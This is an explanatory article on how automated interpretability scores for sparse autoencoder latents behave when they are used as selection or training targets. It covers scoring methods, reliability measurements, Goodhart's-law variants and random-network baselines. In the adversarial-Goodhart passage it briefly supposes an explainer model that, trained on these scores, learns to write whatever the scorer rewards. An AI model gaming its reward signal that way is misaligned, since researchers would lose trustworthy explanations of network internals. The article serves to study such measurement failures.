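# Goodhart effects when interpretability scores become training or selection targets

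## What is an automated interpretability score?

An automated interpretability score, or auto-interp score, measures how well a short description of one component of a neural network predicts when that component is active. One language model writes the description, such as "words for going back or returning". A second language model, often a copy of the first, uses the description to predict which texts will activate the component. The score increases with the accuracy of these predictions.

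The scores come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its parts do. Researchers split a network's internal state into thousands or millions of parts, far more than people could inspect by hand, so they have language models do it. At first, researchers used the scores to check descriptions of the parts. They now also use them to decide how to split the network's state, which parts to study and which descriptions to keep. A decision made to raise the score may leave the parts no easier to understand, or even make them harder.

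### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In the simplest case, each number is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are hard to interpret because they don't respond to a single recognisable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

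The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that the text is in Arabic script. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activation vectors, that is, its own mixture of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the effect in small networks trained on synthetic data, including one that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When features outnumber neurons, some polysemanticity is unavoidable because, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, the pigeonhole principle prevents each feature from having its own neuron.

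Storage of this kind works only while few features are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features, drawn as arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is the projection of the activation vector onto its arrow, with negative results replaced by zero. If only one feature is active, with strength 0.7, the projections are 0.7, −0.35 and −0.35, so the readings are 0.7, 0 and 0, which is correct. If all three are active, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the readings are 0.3, 0 and 0, so the first is too low and the other two features are missed.

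### Sparse autoencoders

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a large stock, one can try to learn the stock from examples. This is dictionary learning, and the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it holds more directions than the activation vector has entries. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few dictionary directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, write its basic form as follows:

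$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). The result $h$ has one entry for each latent (a single unit of the SAE). The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's direction, which is a column of $W_D$, by that latent's activation, and adds up the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

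The third line is the loss that training minimises. Its first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and usually a worse copy. Training holds the length of the decoder columns fixed. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder column to compensate, without making the code sparser.

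A successful latent can be quite specific. Bricken and colleagues found one for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which that latent is active. No single neuron in the model had the same function.

Researchers usually describe a trained SAE by a handful of numbers. Dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents. For one layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. The constant $\lambda$ controls it only indirectly. Some newer designs keep just the $k$ largest activations, which lets the researcher set L0 outright. Explained variance measures the quality of the copy:

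$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. A perfect copy gives 1, and an SAE that always returned the average would give 0. A related number, loss recovered, compares the language model's prediction error with its original activations to its error when they are replaced by the SAE's copies or by zeros. If the error is 3.0 with the originals, 10.0 with zeros and 3.35 with the copies, the SAE has recovered 95 percent of the loss.

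None of these numbers measures whether a latent stands for anything a person could recognise. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of infinite width could reach perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 by keeping a separate latent for every activation vector, and nobody would learn anything from it. Cui and colleagues study a simplified SAE of ordinary width, without offsets or a sparsity penalty, and prove that the reading rule from the three-arrow example is an optimal solution for certain regular arrangements of features. An SAE can therefore minimise its reconstruction loss and still lose features, unless the true features are extremely sparse. Bricken and colleagues looked for one easily measured quantity to guide their training but found none that satisfied them, so they relied partly on reading through latents by eye, which does not scale to a dictionary of a hundred thousand.

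### From neurons to latents

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI devised the automated method for individual neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), slightly before SAEs were widely used on language models. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had written and scored an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier and much smaller model. Most explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

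SAEs offered a great many units, called latents, that might be easier to describe than neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source, three-step pipeline for explaining and scoring latents at that scale. In their tests, latents scored well above neurons.

The first step is to collect activations. Paulo and colleagues ran the language model over 10 million tokens of web text, split into 256-token pieces, and recorded where each latent was active.

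Next, a language model called the explainer (here Llama 3.1 70B) writes an explanation for each latent. It receives 40 short texts on which the latent was active, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. For example, one latent was active in texts containing "will return to", "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer described the latent as active on prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return.

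In the last step, a language model called the scorer uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active in other texts. When comparing ways of writing explanations, Paulo and colleagues used, for each latent, 100 texts that activate it and 100 that do not. They drew the activating texts evenly from ten bands of activation strength, because an explanation that fits the strongest activations may fail on weaker ones.

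The test has three common forms. In simulation, the original form, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. In detection, the scorer reads whole texts and judges which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, it reads texts with certain tokens marked, correctly in some texts and wrongly in others, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

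Detection and fuzzing yield yes-or-no answers, so the score can be accuracy, the share of correct answers. If the scorer also gives its confidence, researchers can use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting as half.

Cost largely explains the move away from simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of running each test on 100,000 latents, with 100 texts per latent and Llama 70B as the scorer. They also asked people to rate 81 explanations against 700 texts on a four-point scale, then computed the rank correlation between those ratings and each score.

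| Test | Form of the score | Estimated cost for 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pearson correlation | $3,600 to $18,700, depending on method | 0.60 |
| Detection | Accuracy or AUROC | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Accuracy or AUROC | $676 | 0.69 |

Fuzzing and detection need less compute than simulation and agree with people about as well. The tests agree less well with one another. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing but only 0.44 for detection. One latent's explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. In fuzzing, the scorer could see that a marked "is" was such a verb, but the explanation hardly helped it pick out the right texts in detection because these verbs turn up in nearly every text. An auto-interp score therefore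 depends on the particular explanation, scorer and test as well as the latent.

### A detection score worked by hand

Suppose the scorer sees a shuffled set of 50 texts that activate the latent for returning and going back, and 50 that do not. It answers yes to 40 of the activating texts and 5 of the others.

The scoring model correctly answers yes for 40 of the 50 activating texts, so its recall is 0.80. It gives 45 yes answers in total, and 40 are right, so its precision is about 0.89. It correctly answers no for 45 of the 50 non-activating texts. The detection score is its accuracy across all 100 texts, which is (40 + 45) / 100 = 0.85.

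The AUROC is calculated by comparing each activating text with each non-activating one, which gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. In 40 × 45 = 1,800 pairs, the activating text got a yes and the other got a no. In 650 pairs, both texts got the same answer (40 × 5 with two yeses, 10 × 45 with two noes), and these count half. In the remaining 50 pairs, the answers were reversed, and these count zero. The AUROC is (1,800 + 325) / 2,500, again 0.85. Accuracy and AUROC are always equal when there are as many activating texts as non-activating ones and the scorer answers only yes or no, but they can differ when it gives confidence levels.

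Chance on this test is 0.5, because a scorer that always said yes would be right half the time. When Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer random explanations, the median score was 0.51. This baseline depends on the mix of texts. Karvonen and colleagues use 14 texts for each latent, 4 chosen because they activate it and 10 drawn at random. If none of the random texts activates the latent, a scorer that always said no would be right on 10 of 14, or 0.71. A score of 0.75, which is well above the baseline on the first test, would then be only slightly above it on the second.

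An even mix of activating and non-activating texts also makes an explanation that fits too many texts look better than it is. Most latents in the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues examined are active in less than 0.1 percent of the data. Suppose the latent in the example is active in one text out of a thousand, and the same scorer is run on 100,000 ordinary texts. It would label as activating 80 of the 100 activating texts and 9,990 of the other 99,900. Fewer than one in a hundred of those labels would be correct, even though the explanation and its score of 0.85 are unchanged. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, illustrates both kinds of error with a feature for the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" has high recall and low precision, while one that mentions "stop" only after "don't" has high precision and low recall.

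To score a whole SAE, researchers average the scores of a sample of its latents. Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000. Researchers usually compare these averages to judge whether one SAE is more interpretable than another.

### Goodhart's law, the proxy and the goal

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a line that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes in its discussion of misspecified objectives. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that people choose a metric as a proxy for a goal, and that the connection between the two breaks down when they aim at the metric.

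The auto-interp score is a proxy for the goal of having features that explain what the network computes. Bricken and colleagues give three requirements for meeting that goal: we can say when each feature is active, we can say what it does to later layers in a way that agrees with the account of when it is active, and the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. Simulation, detection and fuzzing test only the first requirement. OpenAI acknowledged this for its neurons, with the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, but the explanation "active on full stops" would get the same high score in either case.

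Optimising a proxy that differs from the goal does not necessarily do damage. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form holds depends on how often the discrepancy between measure and goal takes extreme values. A researcher can show that an interpretability score does not separate good features from bad ones just by finding bad features with high scores. Showing that raising the score makes features worse requires raising it and measuring the features by some other means before and after. This second experiment is harder, and fewer people have done it.

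The score can act as a target in at least five places.

1. Hyperparameters. Anyone who trains an SAE has to settle on a dictionary size and a level of sparsity, and can train several versions and keep the one with the best average score. Karvonen and colleagues name the tuning of training hyperparameters as one use of their benchmark, in which an auto-interp score is one of eight measures.

2. Architectures. Designers of a new kind of SAE commonly report its auto-interp score beside those of older kinds. The comparison is often inconclusive, since, as Karvonen and colleagues note, the score struggles to separate one architecture from another.

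3. Training losses. Cui and colleagues changed the reconstruction error so that some dimensions counted for more than others, and judged the change by detection-style scores on the 12 layers of a small language model, Pythia-160M. The average gain was 3.8 percentage points, which they took as a sign that the latents had become less polysemantic. Their loss did not contain the score, but the score decided whether the new loss counted as an improvement. Other researchers put a measure of interpretability into the training objective itself, such as the MonoSemanticity Score for image models, which compares the images that activate a latent and needs no written explanation.

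4. Latents. A dictionary of 100,000 latents is too large to study whole, and a natural economy is to keep the latents whose explanations score well and set the others aside. The latents that remain are those a language model could describe in a sentence from examples of input text.

5. Explanations. A researcher can have several explanations written for one latent and keep the winner. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and then revise its explanations in light of the neuron's activations on them. Paulo and colleagues go a step further and propose the scores as a feedback signal for training explainer models, in which case the explainer would learn to write whatever sentences the scorer rewards.

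## What does choosing the highest score select for?

A researcher who keeps the highest-scoring latents keeps some because their activations are easy to describe, and others because the test texts happened to suit them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this effect regressional and distinguishes it from the extremal, causal and adversarial forms of Goodhart's law. Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, which here means picking from existing latents, dictionaries or explanations. A causal effect requires someone to change the thing measured or the test. An adversarial effect requires a second agent that has its own goal and responds to the measure.

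### Four ways a proxy can fail

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Suppose a researcher has detection scores for 250 latents and keeps the ten with the highest scores. A high score can come from quality, luck or both, so those ten will probably have been luckier than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the top of its range.

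In the extremal form, selection leads to cases outside the range where people saw the measure and the goal go together. Sparsity may be an example. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) compared SAEs that keep 32 latents active per token with SAEs that keep 128, and in two common designs the sparser ones tended to get better detection scores. Even if the sparser ones really are easier to understand, following the trend down to one active latent per token would go far outside the range tested. That latent would have to stand for everything the network represents at that token, and it could be easy to describe while leaving most of that out. *Embedded Agency* compares the two selection effects to interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal one harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

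A causal Goodhart effect arises when someone changes something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't affect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from reward models, which are networks trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Likewise, a latent with a clear pattern may give the explainer more to write about, but telling the explainer to write more would lengthen the explanations without making any latent clearer. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where someone sets the measure directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. A researcher could do this by accident in a detection test. If the non-activating texts resemble the activating ones, replacing them with random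 texts will probably raise the score, although the latents and explanations stay the same.

In the standard story about adversarial effects, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. An explainer trained on auto-interp scores, as Paulo and colleagues propose, would similarly be rewarded for whatever raises its score, even without hostile intent. The closest published systems explain things other than latents. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another, using feedback from tests of its earlier explanations. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes a training objective that scores a model's explanation of its own behaviour by how well an outside simulator can use it to predict what the model does.

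*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of this classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional form hardly seems to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because Goodhart described a regularity that collapses under pressure, while in the regressional form the relation between measure and goal stays the same and the person choosing expects too much of the highest scorer. Researchers can still measure this form more directly than the others in feature scoring, because they only have to run the test twice.

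### How much of a lead is luck?

Let $S$ be a latent's score on one run of the test. Split it into $Q$, the average score the latent would get over many runs, and $N$, the noise on this run:

$$S = Q + N$$

Here $Q$ is the latent's true quality as far as the test can measure it. Whether a latent with a high $Q$ helps explain the network is a separate question. Assume that the noise averages zero and is independent of $Q$. The reliability $\rho$ of the score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between latents:

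$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_N^2}$$

The best straight-line prediction of $Q$ from $S$ has a slope equal to the covariance of $Q$ and $S$ divided by the variance of $S$. Because the noise is independent of $Q$, that covariance is just $\sigma_Q^2$, so the slope is $\rho$. If $\mu$ is the mean score of all latents, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \mu + \rho\,(s-\mu)$$

This formula is exact when $Q$ and $N$ are normally distributed. A second run has new noise that still averages zero, so the formula also gives the expected retest score. On average, a winner keeps all of its lead over the mean at a reliability of 1, half at 0.5, and none at 0.

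*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes", and the formula above is the Bayesian correction. If every latent has the same positive reliability, the correction leaves the order unchanged, so the top scorer is still the best choice and the only mistake is to treat its score as accurate. Latents with fewer test texts have noisier scores, and the correction shrinks these further towards the mean, which can change the order.

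The result also depends on the noise having thin tails. If the noise has long tails, the strong form of Goodhart's law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe becomes possible. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to cases where the goal and the gap are not independent.

### How reliable are the scores?

The most direct measurements come from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity to score latents from SAEs trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger, multilingual Apertus-8B. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the concept in the explanation. The score is high if the texts that activate the latent most strongly are the ones that express the concept.

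They changed one part of the scoring pipeline at a time:

- Corpus: the Pile (the mixed text on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or code from GitHub.
- Draw: five random draws of 10 texts from the 100 that activate the latent most strongly.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- Wording: the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. Each condition covered between 100 and 267 latents.

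For each change, van der Ben and colleagues computed the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the variance between latents divided by the sum of that variance and the variance within the same latent across conditions. The ICC estimates the reliability $\rho$ for that kind of change. They call values from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate and values below 0.5 poor. Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

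| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores remain reliable when an explanation is reworded, and detection scores also remain reliable when the explainer changes. Reliability drops much more when new texts are drawn from the same corpus, and every score falls in the poor range. Reliability values fall below zero when two scores of the same latent differ at least as much as scores of different latents. Fuzzing is the most reliable of the four scores when the texts change, but it is the only one with poor reliability under rewording,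 so it seems to depend partly on how the explanation is phrased.

For detection on Pythia under a new draw, the ICC is 0.178, so a latent that scores two standard deviations above the mean has an expected retest score about 0.36 standard deviations above it. Across the five draws, the mean detection score was about 0.62 and the standard deviation about 0.056, so a latent that scored 0.73 should score about 0.64 next time. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of 250 latents would typically score about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and its expected retest score would be about half a standard deviation above it. Under the same model, averaging five draws would raise the reliability to about 0.52.

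Short tests explain some of this noise. Detection used 10 activating and 10 non-activating texts, so with yes-or-no answers, judging one text differently changes the score by 0.05. In the examples that van der Ben and colleagues print, every detection score is 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. Longer tests should be more reliable. Detection is evidently not always this noisy, because Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings. Under the noise model above, a score with a reliability of 0.178 could not correlate with an independent rating at more than $\sqrt{0.178}$, or about 0.42. But short tests are common, and Karvonen and colleagues, for example, used one with 14 texts.

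The choice of texts can change the score even when the explanation barely changes. For one Pythia latent, all five draws of texts led to nearly identical explanations about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. A researcher who compared only the explanations would have missed the variation in simulation scores.

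Scores may also vary with the choice of scorer, which van der Ben and colleagues left out. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which proposes a training method for SAEs, reports that scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 correlate at above 0.81 for every method compared. Three human annotators also repeated the scoring for 30 latents. Their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3 percent of the time, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.74. This is good agreement, but the judges all read the same texts, so it does not show how much a score would change with new texts.

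### Pipeline against architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE architectures on each model. The standard SAE uses a sparsity penalty, BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. They estimated how much of the variance in scores came from the architecture and how much from each part of the pipeline. The table gives these shares as percentages, again with Pythia first.

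| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The figures in the paper's main text are slightly different. For simulation on Pythia, for instance, the share attributed to the draw is 59 percent instead of 50. With either set of figures, the pipeline accounts for far more variance than the architecture.

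The shares add up to about 100 percent in each row, so they leave out differences between latents. They also depend on the options compared. Including GitHub code as a corpus probably increases the corpus share, and dictionaries that differed more in width or sparsity might have increased the architecture share. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the estimates as approximate and do not claim that they hold for other scorers, layers or architectures.

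Architecture has a sizeable share only for detection on Apertus, where the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.70 and the other two averaged about 0.62. This gap may not reflect a real advantage of the architecture, because a BatchTopK SAE on the same model, with the same corpus, explainer and scorer, averaged 0.62 in the experiment on explainers and 0.70 in the experiment on wording.

A latent's score ought to differ between corpora if the latent responds to something common in one kind of text and rare in another. One Pythia latent had explanations about bacteria and disease on the Pile and about computer viruses on GitHub code, with high simulation scores on both, which suggests a broader feature for viruses or infection. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that differences between corpora are not all noise, but they also found poor reliability between the Pile and C4. Both consist largely of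 general web text, so specialisation is an unlikely explanation there.

The study tests a score's reliability (whether it repeats) but not its validity (whether it measures interpretability). Even a perfectly repeatable score could measure the wrong thing, but a score must repeat to be a good guide to the interpretability of an individual latent, whatever it measures on average.

### Why the mean can be stable when the ranking is not

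To compare rankings, van der Ben and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring latents under one condition and counted how many were also in the top ten under another. They divided this count by the overlap expected by chance, so a ratio of 1 means the two lists agree no better than random lists. Under a new draw, the ratio for simulation was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. For detection, it was 2.09 on Pythia and 0.99 on Apertus.

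When the 239 Pythia latents were scored on two different samples of texts, the two lists of the ten top detection scorers shared about 0.9 latents on average, compared with 0.4 for two random lists of ten. With fuzzing, two or three of the top ten reappeared. When the wording changed instead of the texts, about nine of the ten top detection latents on Pythia stayed in the list. A researcher who picks ten latents to study by their detection scores would therefore get an almost entirely different list with another sample of texts.

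The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws. If the noise in each latent's score is independent, the errors largely cancel in the mean. With a reliability of 0.178 and a standard deviation of 0.056, the noise in one latent's score is about 0.05. Averaging over 239 latents divides this by the square root of 239, which gives about 0.003. The means varied a little more than this, but far less than the scores of individual latents. Averaging doesn't reduce the noise in the ranking, because the ranking compares latents one by one.

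Averaging only removes noise that differs from latent to latent. The mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 over the same five draws, far more than independent noise would produce. Apertus had a similar range, and the draws came in the same order on both models. Each draw must have moved the scores of many latents together. This shared movement lowers the ICC for simulation but does not by itself change the ranking. However, the ranking was also no better than chance.

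Choosing a latent and choosing a dictionary therefore carry different risks. The score of one latent may be mostly luck. Averaging over enough latents reduces that luck in a dictionary's mean score, but a change of corpus, draw or explainer that shifts all the scores together can look like a difference between dictionaries. The choice of latents also adds some variation, because the usual benchmark scores a random sample from each SAE, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws before comparing architectures, and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning. All four of their scores have ICCs below 0.5 on both models.

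### Blind proxies and diverging proxies

A perfectly reliable score could still be a poor proxy for the goal. Optimising it gives the weak form of Goodhart's law if good and bad features get the same score, and the strong form if raising the score makes the features worse.

A score can have one fault without the other. If a score does not depend on whether a latent affects the network's output, researchers could raise it for years without making the latents any more or less influential. Another score might separate good latents from bad ones in ordinary dictionaries and stop doing so only after someone has optimised it heavily, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

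Researchers can test whether a score is insensitive to a property that matters by using a null baseline, such as the randomised networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Features from the baseline differ from ordinary ones in that property, and an insensitive score will be similar for both sets.

To test whether a score diverges from its goal, a researcher has to optimise the score and measure the goal separately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* does this for reward models, using a proxy score and a "gold" score. For explanations, a researcher could keep the highest-scoring of 1, 10 and then 100 candidates for each latent, then switch the latent off to check whether the network's output changes as each selected explanation implies.

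Such an experiment has to allow for the regressional effect. The best of 100 candidates will score higher than the best of 10 partly because a larger pool has more chances of a lucky score, so the score will rise faster than the quality of the explanations, even if the quality is also rising. Scoring the winners again on new texts removes the luck, and only a fall in the separate measure is evidence of harm.

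*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) argues from Goodhart's law that optimising detection scores will produce broad labels, such as "plural nouns", whether or not they identify particular features. Its evidence is a collision rate of 82.1 percent, which measures how often different latents share a label. But people wrote those labels without trying to raise a detection score, so the result doesn't test the effect of optimisation. It is evidence that broad labels are common and that a label often fails to identify one latent. To show that optimisation makes this worse, someone would have to select or train explanations for their detection scores and compare the collision rate before and after.

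## Can a model that has learned nothing score well?

A high auto-interp score doesn't show that a network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and ran the usual scoring pipeline. In the larger models, the SAEs scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones.

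### Scoring networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights and in their token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Learned |
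| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random, as above | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | Pythia's weights before training | Pythia's embeddings before training |
| Noise input (the control) | Learned | A new random vector at every occurrence |

In the control, the word "small" enters the network as a different vector each time, whereas in every other version the vector is always the same. The control network therefore cannot identify the token, so its scores should be at chance.

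Each SAE kept 32 latents active per token and had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of these latents and judged them, mainly by fuzzing. The score was the AUROC.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Part of this trend may come from SAE size, because a fixed ratio of 64 gives a larger model a larger SAE. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in a larger SAE are more specific and so easier to classify. Results were similar with detection instead of fuzzing, and with SAEs trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million.

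The control has all the learned weights but scores near chance, while a network with random weights and consistent embeddings can score almost as well as the trained model. A high score therefore seems to depend much more on a stable link between tokens and activations than on training. The control doesn't show that the learned weights are useless, since they had no readable text to process.

Some other faults did lower the score. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for the one-billion-parameter model on only a million tokens, the scores fell sharply in the later layers. But an SAE with 4 active latents per token, and only twice as many latents in total as the activation vector has entries, scored about as well as the standard one, although its explained variance and loss recovered were clearly different.

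### One token or many

Heap and colleagues expected the random networks to yield simpler latents, and the examples they print fit this. In one re-randomised model, a latent in layer 12 is active on the word "small", and its explanation describes adjectives of size. In another, a latent in layer 20 is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its explanation describes people or entities with authority over something, but the examples have only the token in common.

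To measure this, they added up each latent's activation on every distinct token across its top activating examples. If $a_t$ is the total for token $t$, the token-distribution entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t, \qquad p_t = \frac{a_t}{\sum_s a_s}$$

A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

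In the trained models, the entropy rises from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties of the text. In the random networks, it tends to be lower and does not rise in the same way. Average auto-interp scores do not show this difference.

The relation between entropy and score for individual latents explains how the averages can agree. In the random networks, latents that respond to more tokens generally score lower, so the high scores come mostly from latents tied to a few tokens. The trend is weaker in the trained model, which also has latents that respond to many different tokens and still score well. These latents look most like learned concepts.

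Entropy would also make a poor target. The control has consistently high entropy because its latents are active on a mix of unrelated tokens, and a researcher who selected for high entropy alone would favour latents like these. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary and do not equate it with abstractness. A latent that responds to two unrelated words has higher entropy than one that responds to a single word, but is no more abstract.

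### How a random layer keeps sparse structure

It may seem odd that an SAE finds anything describable in a random network. Heap and colleagues offer a toy model. Let $z$ be a long list of features, most of them close to zero on any given input, and suppose that the input $x$ to a layer holds them in superposition, with a little noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions of the features. A layer that multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$ gives

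$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The output is a mixture of the same sparse features, but their directions are now the columns of $WD$. Unless $W$ maps different directions close together, an SAE can look for the new directions as it could for the old ones. In a language model, token identity is sparse in this sense, because each token is absent from most positions in a text.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which the algebra leaves out. Heap and colleagues therefore passed 10,000 mixtures of three sparse features in two dimensions through a small random network with a ReLU. The outputs still lay along distinct arms, with fewer points between them than before, so the network had, if anything, sharpened the structure.

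A larger test used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. SAEs could encode these mixtures much more sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation, at equal explained variance. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a random network, which suggests that random layers produce some sparsity whatever the input. GloVe, a standard set of learned word embeddings, also became easier to encode sparsely after passing through a random network.

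Random layers may preserve sparse structure or create it, and Heap and colleagues do not settle which matters more in the Pythia results. Preservation seems to explain the auto-interp scores better. The scorer is given only text, so sparsity that a layer creates from noise cannot raise the scores unless the active latents also relate to the words in some regular way.

### Where trained and random networks do separate

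Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023 on their one-layer model by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. The SAE on the shuffled network had many single-token latents, including ones for "span", "file" and "nature". The rest responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code, and the researchers could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the token distribution alone would supply. According to Heap and colleagues, auto-interp scores also differed between the trained and shuffled networks in that work, as they did to some extent between trained and randomised versions of the smallest Pythia models.

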